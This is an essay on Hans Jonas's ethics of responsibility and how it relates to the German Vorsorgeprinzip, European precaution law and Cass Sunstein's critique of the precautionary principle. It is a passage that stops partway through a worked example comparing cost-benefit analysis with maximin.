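# Hans Jonas and the precautionary principle in environmental and technology policy

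## German precaution law and Jonas's ethics, 1971 to 1979

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off protecting against it. This is the weak version. A strong version bars an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. Governments apply the principle mostly in environmental and health law, where a chemical or an industrial process may do damage that nobody can yet prove. The English term is usually traced to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the legal principle of acting before anyone has established a danger, from *Vorsorge*, roughly "care in advance".

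Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German Jewish philosopher who studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, became known as a historian of ancient Gnostic religion, and later taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. His best-known book, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979; English edition, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, 1984), presents an ethics for an age in which technology can endanger human existence.

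The dates rule out Jonas as the originator of the precautionary principle, though writers sometimes credit him with it. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson wrote in 2008 that he had formulated it, a claim Bertrand Guillaume disputes in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019). In a lesson for Santa Clara University, Keith Warner and David DeCosse make the milder claim that German policymakers articulated the *Vorsorgeprinzip* in the 1970s and that Jonas developed its ethical implications in the 1980s, before the term passed into English. The dates do not fit this account very well either.

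### The environment programme of 1971

West Germany's federal government sent its first environment programme to parliament on 14 October 1971 (Bundesregierung 1971). Chancellor Willy Brandt signed the covering letter, and the interior ministry under Hans-Dietrich Genscher had led the work. Genscher wrote in his introduction that environmental protection must not only react to damage already done but also prevent future damage "durch Vorsorge und Planung" (through precaution and planning). "Vorsorge" appears again a few pages later, in a passage stating that society must never completely use up nature's capacity to absorb pollution, as a precaution for future generations.

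The programme was nonetheless optimistic. The government called the state of the environment partly alarming and admitted that warnings from scientists and politicians had gone unheeded for years. Yet in the programme's ten summary theses, it promised that technical progress and economic growth need not suffer and that the measures would not overtax the economy. It expected much of the improvement to come from cleaner technology.

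In *Analyse des Umweltprogramms der Bundesregierung von 1971 und dazugehörigem Materialband*, a study for the environment ministry, Martinez and Stelljes (2022) connect this optimism with the reforming mood of Brandt's coalition. They name three main initiators of the programme: Genscher, his state secretary Günter Hartkopf, and Peter Menke-Glückert, who ran the ministry's coordination unit. More than 450 experts in twelve project groups supplied the material in just over three months. Much of the impetus came from the approaching United Nations environment conference, held in Stockholm in 1972.

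Martinez and Stelljes point out that the government hinted at precaution as a principle in 1971 but did not name or define it as one until it updated the programme in 1976. The word and the idea were already in the 1971 text, and a statute was passed between the two versions. Later commentators have tended to read the finished principle back into the first version.

### From hazard prevention to precaution

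German law already had a duty of hazard prevention (*Gefahrenabwehr*), which meant averting harm that was sufficiently probable. Bobbert (2025), in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*, places it between aftercare and precaution. Aftercare repairs damage that has already happened. Her example is the ozone layer, where governments acted in the mid-1980s on a problem that scientists had recognised in the 1970s. Hazard prevention applies when people can foresee damage with a certain degree of probability, as with the radiation rules for nuclear plants. Precaution starts earlier and aims to keep hazards from arising. It includes acting on incomplete knowledge of the kind, extent, probability or cause of a harm, and using water, soil and air sparingly for the sake of later generations.

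In a hypothetical case, a smelter gives off a metal dust that doctors suspect, but cannot show, harms people living downwind. If hazard prevention is the only duty, the authority must show that harm at this dose is sufficiently probable before it can act against the smelter. Under a duty of precaution, the authority can demand a filter because good filters exist, without proving that the smelter's dust would have made anybody ill. This lightens the burden of proof on those who warn of harm but does not shift it wholly to the owner, who does not have to prove the dust harmless to stay in business.

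The *Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*, or Federal Immission Control Act, of 15 March 1974 made this kind of precaution a legal duty. "Immission" is the German term for pollution where it arrives, such as in lungs, in soil or on buildings, whereas an emission is what leaves the chimney. The bill was already before parliament when Brandt sent over the programme in 1971.

The Act centres on "harmful environmental effects", defined in the text reproduced by the Umweltbundesamt (the federal environment agency) as immissions whose kind, extent or duration can cause hazards, significant disadvantages or significant nuisances to the public or the neighbourhood. Operators of plants that need a permit must not cause such effects, which is conventional hazard prevention, and must also take precaution against them. According to the agency's study *Ausgestaltung der Betreiberpflichten des Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetzes*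 (2018), they must build and run their plants with precaution, in particular through measures that match the state of the art. This standard makes the duty enforceable because an inspector can compare a plant's equipment with the best that engineers have shown to work, even when nobody has established a harm to measure.

### When Jonas wrote

*Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?* (Nielsen-Sikora, 2015) dates the start of Jonas's work on his book to about April 1972. The government had published its programme six months earlier. The first public result of Jonas's work was an address in Los Angeles in September 1972 to a congress of learned societies in the field of religion. The American journal *Social Research* published it in English in spring 1973 as "Technology and Responsibility", and published a sequel, "Responsibility Today: The Ethics of an Endangered Future", in spring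 1976. Nielsen-Sikora finds the essentials of Jonas's concept of responsibility already worked out in the sequel. The book appeared five years after the Immission Control Act.

Jonas was thinking about responsibility before the 1970s. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, goes back to a 1961 essay in which Jonas called the human being a mortal trustee of an immortal, divine cause, and to pieces from the late 1960s on medical experiments and the definition of death. These works are still far from a rule about pollution that might prove harmful.

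The ministry did not need to draw on Jonas for the 1976 update, in which the government named the principle, because the word was already in the 1971 programme and the duty in the 1974 Act. The dates still make his influence possible, since an official might have read the 1973 essay.

A shared background more likely explains the resemblance. Nielsen-Sikora places Jonas in the debates of the 1960s and 1970s on futurology, the attempt to make forecasting a science. Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute represented the optimistic side of those debates, and the Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth* (1972) the pessimistic side. Jonas thought the debates lacked a strong philosophy. Martinez and Stelljes, citing the historian Kai Hünemörder, report that Menke-Glückert, in Bonn, was also keenly interested in futures research. But Jonas and German policymakers drew different lessons from it.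 Leading figures in German environmental policy dismissed the Club of Rome's limits as counterproductive and paralysing.

### Jonas's argument

In *The concept of responsibility*, Jonas (1981) summarized his starting point as a syllogism. Technological power has changed the nature and scope of human action. An ethics must match the kinds and powers of action it is meant to govern. Ethical theory therefore needs review and, where necessary, revision.

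Jonas (1973) gives the evidence for the first premise in the earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*. It opens with a chorus from Sophocles's *Antigone* in praise of man, who wears away the earth with his ploughs and catches the creatures of the sea in his nets. In the poem, neither earth nor sea suffers lasting harm. As long as human activity did no lasting harm to nature, people could treat their dealings with it as morally neutral and had to worry only about the immediate effects of their actions on their contemporaries. Following "Love thy neighbor as thyself" requires no forecasting or expertise, and Jonas quotes Kant's opinion that ordinary intelligence is enough to know one's duty.

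Jonas argues that modern technology upsets all of this. Its effects spread across the planet and far into the future, and many cannot be undone. They also accumulate, so people who act later face a situation that those who acted first never saw and for which past experience is no guide. Humans become responsible for the whole biosphere because they now have power over it. Knowing the consequences of action becomes a primary duty, but the ability to predict lags behind the ability to act. Jonas thinks this gap is itself morally important, and it makes admitting ignorance a part of ethics.

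From this Jonas draws the imperative of responsibility: one must act so that the effects of one's action are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He had already used this wording in the 1973 essay, where he also remarked on how the imperative differs from Kant's. Kant's categorical imperative tests whether a person can will a maxim as universal law without contradiction. Jonas observes that sacrificing the future to the present involves no contradiction, even though it ends the series of generations. The command that the series should continue is of a different kind, and he thought that only metaphysics could ground it.

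Even apart from its metaphysics, Jonas's imperative leaves unclear what "genuine" human life is and which actions the imperative covers. "Genuine" implies that bare survival is not enough, but Theis finds only the outline of a definition and suspects that the biblical image of man lies behind it. Nielsen-Sikora points out that few everyday actions affect the survival of the species (a pilot's responsibility for the passengers ends on landing) and that Jonas never settled which ones do. Jonas intended the imperative to add to ordinary morality, which still applies among neighbours.

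Applying the imperative involves two duties. People must first form an idea of the distant effects of their actions, through well-informed thought experiments, and then let that idea move them. The second duty addresses a problem of motivation. People fear a fire in the next room without being taught to, but most feel little about the fate of people three centuries away. Jonas wanted an education of feeling to change this.

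Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, asks whether anyone can have a duty to feel fear, given that people cannot feel it at will and "ought" is commonly held to imply "can". Ferguson reads the duty as a demand for deliberate acts of imagination, which people can perform at will and which tend to change what they feel. This seems the best reading available, and it changes little in Jonas's position, since he had already put the effort of imagination first.

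Jonas called the whole method the heuristics of fear. One of its two uses is to discover what people value. He argued that people recognise an evil more quickly and with less dispute than a good, so they should consult "our fears prior to our wishes". He wrote that fear was a helpful first word in this search, but surely not the last.

Jonas also used fearful forecasts to guide decisions. He held that where forecasts conflict, the prophecy of doom must get a better hearing than the prophecy of bliss. Nielsen-Sikora cites his Latin tag for this rule, *in dubio pro malo* (when in doubt, go by the bad forecast), and his comparison with Descartes. Descartes treated everything doubtful as if it were false in order to find certain truth, whereas Jonas would treat a doubtful but possible harm as if it were certain in order to reach a safe decision. A reader can accept that imagining the loss of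 something may well show what it is worth, yet reject the further claim that the worst forecast should settle what to do. Jonas bases that further claim on irreversibility. People who give up a benefit because of a false alarm may still be able to recover it, but if they act on a false reassurance there may be no way back.

The strictest part of Jonas's argument is that neither the existence nor the essence of humanity as a whole may be "made a stake in the hazards of an action", a passage Warner and DeCosse quote for Santa Clara University. He called this an unqualified command. A project might, for example, have a 99 per cent chance of bringing lasting abundance and a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. Someone who weighs each outcome by its probability would accept the project if the abundance were great enough, but Jonas would refuse it however great the abundance.

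### The attempt to ground the duty

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas tried to explain why there should be human beings in the future at all. He conceded that people who do not exist have no claim to come into existence, and that a duty towards them might be impossible to justify without religion, but he sought to justify it from metaphysics alone. Theis follows the attempt step by step.

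Jonas's argument begins with purposes. A hammer's purpose belongs to its maker or user, but a cat stalking a mouse acts towards an end that nobody gave it and that it does not consciously plan. Jonas reasoned that nature is one and evolution is continuous, so the purposes evident in human beings cannot have come from something wholly without purpose. He concluded that nature must have purposes, or something like them, at every level, and that life itself is at least one of them. Young, in *Hans Jonas*, calls this nature's "volition" towards the evolution of conscious life.

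Jonas argued that wherever there is a purpose, reaching it is good and missing it is bad, at least relative to that purpose. He needed more than relative goods, so he held that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself and infinitely superior to a world without any. Anyone with free will who can protect such a good is obliged to do so. Humans have free will and now also have the power to destroy. They are also the only beings able to take responsibility, so if they vanish, responsibility vanishes with them. Jonas therefore considered ensuring that humans continue to exist the first duty of collective action.

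The standard objection is that this derives an "ought" from an "is". David Hume remarked in the eighteenth century that no description yields a command without some further assumption, and G. E. Moore in 1903 attacked what he called the naturalistic fallacy. Jonas replied with the example of the newborn child, whose mere breathing, he wrote, addresses an undeniable "ought" to the world around it, to take care of it. The example is strong, because hardly anyone would ask for a further premise before accepting that duty. But Hume could agree that people recognise an obligation at once when they see a helpless child, without giving up his objection. The example is also hard to extend to the people of the far future, the case Jonas cared about most, because they do not exist yet.

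Guillaume thinks that Jonas's reasoning is normative from beginning to end and so risks being circular, a fault missed by the usual objection that Jonas slips from facts to norms by accident. He and Theis both trace the problem to Jonas's claim that purpose is superior to purposelessness. Jonas calls this claim intuitively certain and treats it as an axiom, but concedes in a footnote that his appeal to it is something of an *argumentum ad hominem*, since it relies on a preference his readers already have. The two critics are right that the argument depends on this axiom. Anyone who grants it needs little further argument to reach a duty to preserve humanity, and Jonas's long discussion of cats and hammers gives no independent reason to grant it. Guillaume also doubts that Jonas kept religion out of the argument, and cites a passage on a diffuse inwardness in all matter.

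In 1973 Jonas also wondered whether the biosphere might have a moral claim on people apart from its use to them. Theis finds the book's answer ambiguous, because nature has a dignity of its own but must yield to the higher dignity of man. In practice, the duties to nature and to humanity largely coincide, because humanity cannot last without the rest of nature.

### Two kinds of precaution

The drafters in Bonn did not have to resolve these difficulties, because a parliament can impose a duty on smelters without first proving that being is better than nothing. This is one difference between the law and Jonas's ethics, which Guillaume compares directly. He grants that they are similar in spirit, since *Vorsorge* contains *Sorge* (care), and care for what is vulnerable is the core of Jonas's ethics. But Jonas never uses the term *Vorsorgeprinzip*. He uses *Vorsicht*, which the American edition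 translates as "caution".

The legal principle and Jonas's ethics differ most clearly on uncertainty. In Guillaume's account of the legal principle, ignorance is temporary, so authorities take provisional measures and adjust them as the science improves. Jonas thought that the uncertainty about large-scale technology would never go away, because each new power to act exceeds our ability to predict its effects. In his view, we therefore cannot wait for better data and must imagine the consequences we cannot know. Probability also matters less to him. A regulator wants to know how likely a harm is, even roughly, whereas for Jonas the mere possibility of the worst outcome can be enough to justify precaution.

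Legal precaution and Jonas's ethics also differ in how binding the duty is. Legal precaution balances interests, proceeds in small steps and lets economic considerations moderate the result, whereas Jonas's duty is absolute. The 1971 programme supports Guillaume's contrast with its assurance that growth need not suffer. The Immission Control Act fits the contrast less well. Its state-of-the-art standard takes account of what is practicable, but the operator's duty is continuing and becomes stricter as engineering advances, whether or not anyone has learned more about the harm.

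Guillaume finds both the legal precautionary principle and Jonas's ethics inadequate. He expects the legal principle to fail against planetary problems because its content is too weak for the stakes, and he regards it as a subtle version of the ambition to master nature that it claims to criticise. Jonas's ethics has strong enough content but no settled political form. Jonas did not resolve how a democracy could live by an absolute duty to the future, and this later exposed him to the charge of favouring authoritarian rule.

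## Jonas in German politics and precaution in European law, 1979 to 2001

*Das Prinzip Verantwortung* brought Jonas worldwide recognition at 76. According to Nielsen-Sikora's 2017 survey of its reception, philosophers were slower to warm to the book than the general public. He cites several reasons for its success from Vittorio Hösle, a philosopher who built on Jonas's ethics. Hösle thought that conservatives liked the criticism of the Marxist utopian Ernst Bloch, author of *The Principle of Hope*, while the left liked the ecology. He also thought that Germans who read a Jewish author could believe they were helping to make amends for German crimes. He regretted that Jonas had left out economics and the theory of the state. All this made the book convenient for politicians, because members of any party could invoke it and it contained few instructions they could be criticized for ignoring.

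### The Copenhagen hearing of 1981

Ulrich Eibach (1981), a Protestant theologian and ethicist from the University of Bonn, made an early attempt to turn Jonas's imperative into a test for a particular technology. His paper, *Ethische Aspekte genetischer Forschung und Technik aus protestantischer Sicht*, was a contribution to a hearing on genetic research that the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe held in the Danish parliament in May 1981. The Assembly is made up of national parliamentarians and can recommend but not legislate.

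Eibach named Jonas as the source of his imperative but widened it. Jonas had asked only that actions be compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. Eibach wanted people to act so that the consequences cannot destroy, "or even endanger or diminish", the possibility of meaningful human life and its environment, now or in the future. Read literally, "diminish" would rule out much of ordinary industry. Eibach made the rule workable by calling for permanent feedback between actions and their consequences, since long-term forecasts are rarely possible and people must act anyway. The deeper the intervention in nature, the more thoroughly he wanted researchers to examine each small step.

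Eibach did not think genetic engineering wrong in itself. Two American scientists, Robert Sinsheimer and George Wald, had objected that gene transfer crosses the barriers between species that evolved naturally. Eibach replied that nature contains disease and destruction as well as order, so it cannot supply binding moral rules. He judged an intervention by its purpose and means, and the purposes he accepted were preservation, protection and healing.

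Jonas held that causing an evil is worse than failing to prevent one, so the duty not to injure people comes before the duty to heal them. He therefore required that promised cures be certain to far outweigh the side effects. He concluded that the burden of proof lies with advocates of genetic research, who must show that it is harmless, and not with its critics. But he also thought that other values can sometimes limit even the most important ones, and he accepted some risk of injury for the sake of a cure. He made no such allowance where the existence of humanity was at stake.

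The paper shows that Jonas's ethics had reached a European parliamentary forum within two years of the book's publication, but not that the parliamentarians adopted it. In January 1982 the Assembly recommended that governments recognise a right to inherit a genetic pattern that nobody has artificially changed, with exceptions such as therapy. Such a right belongs to the tradition of human dignity and can be justified without Jonas's imperative or Eibach's burden of proof.

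### The Peace Prize of 1987

In 1987 the German book trade gave Jonas its Peace Prize, a prominent national award. In *Laudatio*, a speech at the ceremony, the philosopher Robert Spaemann (1987) drew a practical rule from the book. He revived the term tutiorism, which in seventeenth-century moral theology meant the doctrine that one must take the safer course when in doubt. He argued that the modern maxim "in doubt, for freedom" should give way to "in doubt, for life". Where damage to life on earth could be large and irreversible, he said, people must prove harmlessness, and governments should remove the suspected causes of an environmental catastrophe before scientists have finished analysing them. He added that economic and political arguments must not prevent this. His position is the strong version of the precautionary principle, although he did not use that name.

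Jonas was more tentative in his acceptance speech. He began with the dying Faust, who in Goethe's play dreams of reclaiming land from the sea and holding back the flood. Jonas said that people must now protect the ocean from human activity more than they must protect themselves from the ocean. He said the duty of restraint fell first on the rich industrial countries and called it obscene to preach conservation to the hungry.

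He also answered the charge that he favoured dictatorship. He had once warned of a "spectre of tyranny", and readers had taken this as a recommendation. He said he had meant that an extreme emergency leaves no room for the slow decisions of democracy, so democracies must act before one arises.

To this end, he proposed that informed people without interests of their own educate the public, and that the resulting consensus then enter the constitution. He admitted that he knew little about constitutional law, but experts had told him of one possibility. Decisions about new technologies with potentially irreversible effects on later generations could be taken away from the market and reserved for the legislature, which could permit such technologies only after long moratoria, by qualified majorities or under similar hurdles. Basic rights protect individuals by leaving them free to do whatever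 the law does not forbid. This proposal would reverse that rule for such technologies, forbidding any that the legislature had not expressly permitted.

This was the closest Jonas came to giving his ethics a political form, and that form was democratic. The scheme has considerable limits. The main one, which Jonas himself named, is that it would cover only new and specific inventions, while most of the damage he feared came from consumption already under way. He did not know how to reduce that consumption without causing mass unemployment, and left the problem to economists. He put some of his hope in small disasters. Chernobyl and the dying German forests, he said, had already had more effect on most people than any preaching of foresight. Someone would also have to decide which inventions belong in the restricted class, and that decision requires the kind of forecast that Jonas thought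 people were poor at making.

### Claims about his influence on politicians

The publisher of Jonas's collected works goes much further in a synopsis reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's. It says that leading Social Democrats, from Hans-Jochen Vogel and Volker Hauff to Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, spelled out Jonas's ethics, that Genscher based a policy of worldwide responsibility on Jonas's theses, and that the Bundestag argued over how to interpret him. The publisher cites no speech, debate or bill for these claims.

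An interviewer, introducing a conversation in Jonas's *Das Prinzip Verantwortung in der technisch-industriellen Welt* (1990), recalled that Schmidt, while Chancellor, was asked what he was taking on holiday to the Brahmsee, a lake in northern Germany, and named *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*. Schmidt therefore probably knew the book, or at least thought it a good one to mention, but the anecdote does not link it to any decision by his government.

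The claims about Vogel and Hauff have even less support, though they are plausible because both men were prominent in a party that was arguing about growth and nuclear power. The claim about Genscher also lacks support. If he borrowed from Jonas's book, he would have done so later, as foreign minister, because his environment programme of 1971 came eight years before it.

The publisher makes the boldest claim, that the United Nations commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Norwegian prime minister, derived the idea of sustainable development from the imperative of responsibility in 1987. Jonas's idea could have reached the commission through Hauff, who was a member. But the term "sustainable development" was already in the subtitle of the *World Conservation Strategy*, which three international conservation bodies published in 1980. Brundtland also called for a new era of cleaner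 and fairer economic growth, whereas Jonas asked the rich countries to consume less. Both took future generations seriously, but so did many other people by the 1980s.

### Article 20a of the Basic Law

In 1994 Germany added Article 20a to its constitution, the Basic Law. The article commits the state to protecting the natural foundations of life, "also in responsibility for future generations". The wording sounds like Jonas, and researchers can check the drafters' papers for evidence of whether he inspired it.

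The Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht der Gemeinsamen Verfassungskommission* (1993) records how a joint commission of the two legislative chambers arrived at the text after reunification. All parties wanted environmental protection in the constitution, as a panel of experts appointed in 1981 had recommended, but they disagreed about whether the environment should be protected only for people's sake. The Christian Democrats held that human dignity made people the measure of all state action, while the Social Democrats wanted to protect the environment for its own sake as well. The parties also disagreed about whether the courts as well, or only the legislature, should define what the duty required.

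In February 1993, a compromise that did not mention future generations narrowly missed the required two-thirds majority, with 41 votes for and 21 against. On the same day, the commission rejected a proposal from the state of Hesse that the interests of future generations deserved special respect. Informal talks then produced a text in July that contained the new phrase. It passed by 43 votes to 14. The commission justified the wording on the grounds that constitutional objectives concern the future in any case, and that later generations depend on the natural foundations of life as much as the present one does.

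Jonas does not appear in these reasons. Somebody may have mentioned him in the informal talks or in the Bundestag's final debate on 30 June 1994 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 12/238*, 1994). But no document supports calling the article his work, and its content suggests otherwise. It contains no moratoria, special majorities or ban on whatever the legislature has not approved, all of which he had suggested in 1987. The commission gave environmental protection the same rank as other constitutional goods, so the state must balance it against them, whereas Jonas did not treat his first duty as one good among several. The commission also ruled out lawsuits by individuals based on the article alone.

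For a long time Article 20a had little force of its own. Parliament added the protection of animals to it in 2002, as the journal Blätter notes. *Klimaschutz im Grundgesetz* (2016), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, advised that the article covered the climate but set no particular level of protection, and that the legal consequences of its reference to future generations were still unsettled. In its climate decision of March 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the article obliges the state to work towards climate neutrality and, where the science is uncertain, to take account of reliable indications of serious or irreversible harm.

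### Rio and Maastricht

The path of precaution into international law can be traced without reference to Jonas. West Germany pressed for the principle in talks on North Sea pollution, and in London in 1987 the coastal states agreed that controls on the most dangerous substances might be necessary before there was clear proof of a causal link. In 1992, two texts applied the principle much more widely.

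At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments adopted a declaration whose Principle 15 is still the standard statement of the weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. States are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities", so less is expected of poor countries. Principle 15 rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, so a government that does nothing because a measure costs too much can still claim to comply. It also doesn't require anyone to prove that a product is safe.

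The Maastricht Treaty, which European governments had signed that February, required the Community's environmental policy to rest on the precautionary principle, alongside the principles of preventing damage, correcting it at source and making the polluter pay. This bound the European institutions in a way that the Rio declaration did not bind states. But the treaty was vaguer than the declaration because it did not define the principle, so officials and judges had to work out what evidence of a threat was enough to justify a measure and how far the measure could go.

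The European Court of Justice soon applied the idea to health. In 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef because of BSE, a cattle disease that scientists had begun to link to a fatal brain disease in humans. Britain challenged the ban, but the court upheld it in 1998, reasoning that when the existence or extent of a health risk is uncertain, European institutions may act before its reality and seriousness are fully apparent.

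### The Commission's conditions of 2000

Trading partners suspected that precaution was disguised protectionism. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against the European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, because the Community had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The Commission needed to show that it applied the precautionary principle according to rules, and in February 2000 it published a *Communication on the precautionary principle*.

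The Commission first explained that the principle applies only when scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect and evaluated the evidence as fully as they can, but the risk remains too uncertain to determine. Politicians then decide whether to act, because how much risk a society should accept is a political question. This starting point differs from Jonas's heuristics of fear because an imagined disaster is not enough without a scientific evaluation.

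If the authorities do act, six conditions apply, which a ban from two months earlier helps to explain. In December 1999 the Commission banned six phthalates (plastic softeners) from soft PVC toys that children under three are meant to put in their mouths.

Proportionality means that a measure must fit the level of protection the authorities have chosen. The toy ban covered the use in which small children were most likely to swallow the chemicals and left other PVC products on sale. The Commission holds that a total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but that authorities should consider milder measures first. Non-discrimination means treating comparable cases alike, so a regulator cannot ban an imported toy and allow a local one with the same softener. Consistency requires a measure to be similar in scope and nature to those already taken in comparable fields where the data are complete.

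The fourth condition is that authorities examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The Commission wanted this to include an economic cost-benefit analysis where feasible, but authorities should also consider how effective the options are and whether the public finds them acceptable. Health takes priority over economic interests. These criteria leave enough room for judgement that two authorities with the same figures could reach opposite decisions and both satisfy the condition.

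Review means that a measure lasts only while the evidence remains incomplete and the risk too high to accept, and that research must continue in the meantime. The Commission kept renewing the temporary toy ban until the Community passed permanent legislation in 2005.

The last condition is that a measure should be able to assign the burden of proof, meaning the responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Commission pointed out that European law already put this burden on the makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives, who had to get approval before selling their products. For most other products, a consumer or public authority had to show the danger. The Commission was willing to shift the burden to the manufacturer case by case, but refused to make this a general rule. Spaemann had wanted such a rule for every large and irreversible threat. Jonas's constitutional proposal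 of 1987 was narrower and resembled in form the approval procedures that already existed for medicines.

### The directive on genetically modified organisms

Twenty years after Eibach's paper, the Community put the burden of proof for releasing genetically modified organisms largely where he had wanted it. Directive 2001/18/EC, adopted in March 2001, replaced a 1990 law and expressly invoked the precautionary principle. The Community approved no new genetically modified organism for the market from October 1998 to 2004, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new authorisations until the rules were tightened.

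Suppose a company has developed maize that produces a toxin against moth larvae and wants to sell the seed. Under the directive as adopted in 2001, the company has to pass two separate procedures.

| Step | What the company must submit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial | Technical dossier, environmental risk assessment, monitoring plan | The authority of the country where the trial will take place |
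| Sale | Updated risk assessment with trial results, monitoring plan, labelling proposal | The authority that receives the application; if other countries or the Commission maintain objections, a decision at European level |
| Renewal, after ten years at most | Report on the monitoring results and any new information on risks | The same procedure, in simplified form |

Before the field trial, the company must compare the maize with its unmodified parent and list the ways in which the difference might do harm. For example, the toxin might kill butterflies it was not meant to kill, or the new gene might spread to other plants. For each effect, the company estimates first how bad the consequences would be and then how likely they are. The directive's annex warns assessors not to discount a harmful effect because it is unlikely. Jonas would have approved of considering the worst case before its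 probability, but the final judgement combines the two.

The authority has 90 days to answer, not counting time spent waiting for further information, and the company may not plant anything without the authority's written consent. Containment may be relaxed and the scale increased only if the results of the previous step, such as this trial, show that it is safe to go on. This rule resembles Eibach's demand that each small step be examined, but a more likely source is the OECD, the organisation of industrialised countries, which had recommended a step-by-step approach to such releases in 1986.

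To get permission to sell, the company applies to one national authority, which writes an assessment. If the assessment is favourable, the other member states and the Commission have 60 days to comment or object. Throughout, the company must supply the evidence, and silence or missing data count against it. It does not have to prove that harm is impossible, which no experiment could do. The directive's procedure is therefore strong, since it forbids release until an authority permits it, but its standard of proof is more moderate.

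Suppose the seed has been on sale for three years when a new study finds that its pollen kills a protected butterfly. The company must immediately take the measures needed to protect health and the environment and inform the authority. The consent can then be amended or withdrawn. A member state may also provisionally restrict or ban the maize on its own territory, but it needs new information or a new scientific assessment and must give detailed grounds. The Community then decides whether the national ban may stand. The burden of proof has thus moved from the company, which had to make the case for the maize before consent, to the government that wants to stop it.

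Withdrawing consent ends the sale of the seed but does not remove a gene that has already spread to other plants. The trials before the first sale are the only real protection against that kind of harm.

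## Cass Sunstein's critique of precaution and the replies to it

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that governments cannot use the precautionary principle to decide which risks to act on. He makes this case most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). His criticism rests on what precautionary assessments leave out. Under the directive of 2001, for example, a company had to examine what modified maize might do to butterflies, but its risk assessment did not cover what people might lose if the maize never reached the market. Sunstein still supports regulation, and in the same book he calls for far more aggressive action against smoking and significant steps against global warming.

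### What the strong version forbids

Sunstein accepts the weak version. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), a forerunner of the book, he calls it a truism, since people buy smoke detectors without proof that they will need them. He adds that it is still useful, because not everyone accepts it. Interest groups often demand unambiguous evidence of harm, and in one survey nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

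Sunstein criticizes a rule that would oblige government to regulate any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Some people do support such a rule, and Sunstein cites the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a US Senate subcommittee that where the risk of damage is significant but uncertain, an activity should not go ahead until science shows that the damage will not occur.

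Nuclear power shows the trouble with this rule. A reactor might have a catastrophic accident, so the rule calls for a ban. But a country that gives up reactors may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the rule also forbids the ban. Sunstein therefore calls the strong version incoherent. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he writes that it leads "in no direction at all".

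Regulation can do harm by depriving people of a benefit. Officials who require long trials of a new medicine protect patients from side effects, but other patients go without a drug that might have saved them. Regulation can also replace one hazard with another. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos, a court pointed out that many of the likely replacements were known to cause cancer.

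Sunstein's argument succeeds against the rule as he defines it, but European law contains little of that rule. The Commission's 2000 conditions, which he found generally sensible, already included examining the costs of acting and of not acting. The directive on genetically modified organisms is more open to his criticism, because its risk assessment leaves out the harm that refusing approval might do.

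### Why it still seems to give guidance

Sunstein argues that the strong version is popular, even if it forbids everything, because people see only some of the risks they face. He draws on behavioural economics to explain why they miss the others.

Sunstein describes the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind. He notes that heat waves get little public attention while air travel worries many people, partly because its dangers come readily to mind. Probability neglect means focusing on the worst outcome without asking how likely it is. Loss aversion makes people mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, so they give a drug's side effects more weight than the cures it might bring. Sunstein also describes a mistaken belief that nature is benign, and "system neglect", a failure to consider a remedy's effects beyond the problem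 it was meant to solve. Someone who remembers Chernobyl, does not ask how often reactors fail and never thinks of the coal plant that would replace one will see a ban on nuclear power as simply cautious.

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein adds that fear has social causes. People pick up fears from one another, and groups that discuss a danger often end up more frightened than their members were at the start.

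These mechanisms explain why people favour a precaution but do not show whether it is justified. They can also make people too calm. The availability heuristic leads people to underrate a disaster that has never happened, because they cannot recall an example. Sunstein accepts that people can fear too little as well as too much, and he devotes a chapter to foolish failures to take precautions.

### Sunstein's alternatives

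In 2003 Sunstein offered no replacement for the precautionary principle and only urged regulators to take a wider view. In 2005, in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, he recommended an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For such risks, regulators might do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

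For many other problems, Sunstein prefers cost-benefit analysis because it makes officials count the risks on every side. This requires putting a price on risk. In one of his illustrations, removing a 1 in 100,000 chance of death is worth $50, which comes to $5 million for each death prevented. In his example of arsenic in American drinking water, a stricter limit would have cost a little over $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save each year ranged from five to more than a hundred. At $5 million a life, the limit is worth its cost if it saves more than about forty people a year. The estimates fall on both sides of forty, so officials can use the calculation to identify what they need to find out, but not to settle what they should do.

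An invented example shows how cost-benefit analysis and maximin can differ. Permitting a technology yields a gain of 100 unless it causes a catastrophe, which has probability *p* and brings a loss of 10,000. A ban yields 0 either way. The expected value of permission is 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p*, or 100 − 10,100*p*, which is above zero when *p* is below about 1 per cent. An official using cost-benefit analysis would therefore permit the technology if *p* were 0.1 per cent, for an expected gain of 89.9, but ban it at 2 per cent, where the expected loss is 102.

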